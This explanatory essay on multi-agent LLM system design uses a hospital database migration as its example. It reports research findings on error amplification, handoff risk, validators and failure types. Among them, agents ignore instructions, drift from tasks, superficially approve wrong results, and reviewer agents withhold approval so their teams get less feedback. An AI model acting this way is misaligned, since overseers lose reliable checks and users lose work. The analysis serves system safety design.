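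Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and coordinated teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that errors cause, based on the length of the agents' records. They are not counts of failed tasks, since a single agent already failed more than half of the tasks and no team could have failed 17 times as many. Kim and colleagues put the amplification in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. A coordinator that checks the work seems to help, but much less than the larger figures suggest.

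They also suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at best. The statistical term behind it was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and agents that debated as equals beat a single agent on office work, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks each, and newer models may behave differently.

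Teams often look better than they are because researchers compare them with one attempt by one model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model could make several attempts. In one of the studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, and a simple vote among five separate answers was right 74.7% of the time.

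There is a mathematical reason not to expect too much from discussion. Let *Y* be the right answer, *S* the material that every agent receives and *M* the messages between them. If the agents have no other evidence, the messages depend only on *S* and chance, so

*I*(*Y*; *M* | *S*) = 0

So someone who already has *S* can learn nothing more about *Y* from the messages. Discussion can still help a model make better use of *S*, but so can more attempts. Discussion adds information only if at least one agent has evidence the others lack and passes it on. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test with divided evidence, debating agents did worse than random guessing among four options.

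### The length at which splitting a task pays

Sometimes the best reason to divide a task is that an agent gets worse as its context fills up. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this against what each handoff loses. They measure the risk of a step as *g* = −ln(1 − ε), where ε is the chance that the step fails. Using logarithms lets us add up the risks of the steps instead of multiplying their chances of success:

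total risk *G* = sum of *g* over all steps + *h* × number of handoffs

chance of success = *e*<sup>−*G*</sup>

Here *h* is the risk each handoff adds. In their illustration, an agent reconciles a ledger, starting with 1,000 tokens (units of text) and adding 400 at every step. A new agent starts with the task and a 300-token summary. With *c* tokens in the context, *g* is 0.002 + 0.000005*c*, and *h* is 0.02. The formula then gives these chances of success:

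| Steps | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 88%, with one step each |
| 20 | 57% | 71%, with five steps each |
| 100 | Below 0.1% | 16%, with five steps each |

On a short task, handoffs do more harm than good. On a long one, a single agent becomes so unreliable that handoffs are worthwhile. Anchan and Sen measured both effects on a real ledger task and predicted that a system of agents handling five steps each would start to outperform a single agent at 10 steps. The divided system did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the predictions. They used one model and one task and tested nothing shorter than 20 steps, so the turning point is unconfirmed. But their approach explains how some studies can find that teams waste effort while others find that they are essential. On these grounds, the hospital has little reason to divide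 the work of a five-step move, unless the steps turn out to be long.

### Roles that keep evidence out

A module that controls access to outside evidence can do more harm than one that judges badly. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) had a planner, an executor and a reviewer, all using the same model, solve mathematics and science problems together. An outside evaluator that knew the right answers gave a hint after each wrong submission, but the team could submit an answer only when the reviewer approved it.

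Removing all the role instructions helped teams recover after a wrong answer, without making their first submitted answers less accurate. Teams with assigned roles recovered less often because their reviewers often withheld approval, which left the teams with less feedback. In a follow-up with one model and 400 problems, Yang and colleagues kept the roles but forced the team to submit an answer in every round, and recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3%.

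Few real projects have a way to test a plan that reliably shows whether it is right and does no harm if it is wrong. A trial restore on a spare machine comes fairly close, so the hospital should run one before the deletion, whether or not the AI reviewer approves the plan.

### What goes wrong in multi-agent systems

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed a list of 14 failure types in three groups and used a language model to label 1,642 records from seven multi-agent systems.

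| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent ignores the task's instructions (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent drifts away from the task (7.4%) |
| Checking the work | 23.5% | An agent approves a wrong result (9.1%) |

(Some summaries, including *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), give about 42% and 37% for the first two groups, because the shares changed between revisions of the paper.)

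Agents stepped outside their assigned roles in only 1.5% of the failures, so clearer role descriptions alone would probably not prevent many of them. Cemri and colleagues also found that the checks were often superficial.

The shares don't show which failures matter most. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list of failure types to newer models that were diagnosing faults in computer systems. With Gemini 3 Flash, an agent wrongly approved something in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, the largest gap of any type. Part of this gap is almost inevitable, because a run that ends with a wrong answer usually includes a check that approved it. But half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained a wrong approval, so a good result is weak evidence that the checking module works.

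A chain of stages can create false confidence. In one forecasting system from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the system gave a confident forecast anyway.

### A planner that proposes and a validator that rejects

A checking module can be a formal validator instead of another language model. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a generate-and-test design in which a language model suggests a plan and formal validators test it against explicit rules. If the plan breaks a rule, the model tries again.

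The rules list what must be true before each action and what becomes true afterwards. A validator starts with a list of known facts, goes through the plan in order, and updates the facts after each step. For the hospital, the rules might look like this:

| Action | What must be true first | What becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| Close bookings | Nothing | Nobody can change the appointments |
| Copy records | Nobody can change the appointments | The new database has the records |
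| Compare databases | The new database has the records | The databases match |
| Connect the software | The databases match | The software uses the new database |
| Delete the old database | The software uses the new database, and staff can restore the backup | The old database is gone |

No step in the hospital's original plan establishes that staff can restore the backup. The validator therefore rejects the deletion unless the list of known facts already includes this.

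The validator and the planner make different kinds of errors. A language model can miss a condition in a long plan, or make a mistake in one run and avoid it in the next. A correctly written validator applies every rule every time, regardless of how the plan is worded. When it accepts a bad plan, a rule or fact is wrong or missing, and someone can find and correct it for all later plans.

But the validator checks the plan against a description of the hospital, and the description can be wrong. If someone copies "backups complete and tested" from the runbook into the list of known facts, the validator will approve the deletion every time. The hospital can prevent this by letting only a successful trial restore add that fact to the list. The validator would still miss anything that nobody thought to describe, such as another department's software that reads the old database. And if the planner's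 model also writes the validator's rules, the same errors may end up in both the plan and the rules.

Models have become much better at planning since 2024, so the paper's title is out of date. The doubts it raised about letting models check their own work have held up better. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, models reviewing code could barely tell right from wrong. Developers have also extended formal checks beyond the plan. *Maat* (2026), for example, uses fixed rules to check each handoff for missing fields and changed details. Such a rule could block any handoff that mentions the deletion but omits the stop label.

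### When safeguards cause accidents

Every validator, monitor and handoff rule is also a part that can fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for people to step in. Adding safeguards to such a system can make it more complex and so create new ways to fail. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

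Modules can cause an accident together even when each one works as its designer intended. Suppose the hospital adds a monitor that restarts any step that seems to be stuck. On Saturday night, the checker reads so much from the old database that copying slows down. The monitor restarts the copy, which leaves thousands of duplicate appointments in the new database. The record counts no longer match, so the agent stops, leaving the booking system closed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes from accidents of this kind that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system.

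In Kim and colleagues' experiments, 1.8% of errors in coordinated teams were coordination failures, such as misread messages. When the agents could also talk directly to each other, the figure rose to 12.4%, and the teams' average success rate was no better.

Perrow's theory is hard to test, because people often decide that a system was tightly coupled only after it has failed. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control also pointed out that some organisations run such systems for years with very few accidents. Keeping the old database for a month is sound advice whether or not the theory is right. It loosens the coupling by giving staff time to notice a problem that all the modules missed, and it adds no new module that could interfere with the others.

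### Which boundaries the hospital should keep

A boundary between modules is worth having if

*b* × *L* > *e* × *H* + *c*

where *b* is the chance that it stops a serious mistake, *L* is the loss from that mistake, *e* is the chance that the handoff itself causes trouble, *H* is the cost of that trouble and *c* is the cost of running the boundary.

A small program might hold the only permission to delete databases. As before, the deletion has a 1% chance of destroying appointments worth 500 hours of work. If the program prevents 90% of such mistakes, it saves an average of 4.5 hours per deletion. If it also wrongly blocks 5% of sound deletions, and each block causes a half-hour delay, the average delay is less than two minutes. The program is worthwhile if running it takes less than about four and a half hours of work per deletion.

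Now suppose the hospital gives copying, comparing and connecting to three separate agents. If this prevents one 20-hour mistake in 500 moves, it saves 0.04 hours per move on average. But if each of the two handoffs has a 2% chance of causing a 20-hour mistake, together they add 0.8 hours per move on average, so the division does more harm than good even if the extra agents are free.

| Boundary | What differs across it | Worth having? |
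|---|---|---|
| Between the planner and the acting agent | The planner can read the databases but not change them | Yes |
| Between the acting agent and the restore script | The script's result comes from the backup itself | Yes |
| Between the acting agent and the deletion program | The program requires a successful restore and the administrator's permission | Yes |
| Between the planner and an agent that summarises the runbook | The planner sees less of the original material | No |
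| Between agents that copy, compare and connect | Only their instructions | No |

The deletion program should accept only a few fixed fields, such as the database's name, the restore result and the administrator's approval, because a condition is less likely to turn into a suggestion in a short message. If any field is empty, the program should delete nothing. One person should be responsible for the whole move, including the written request that every module receives. Before the planner starts, that person should add the trial restore missing from the original request.
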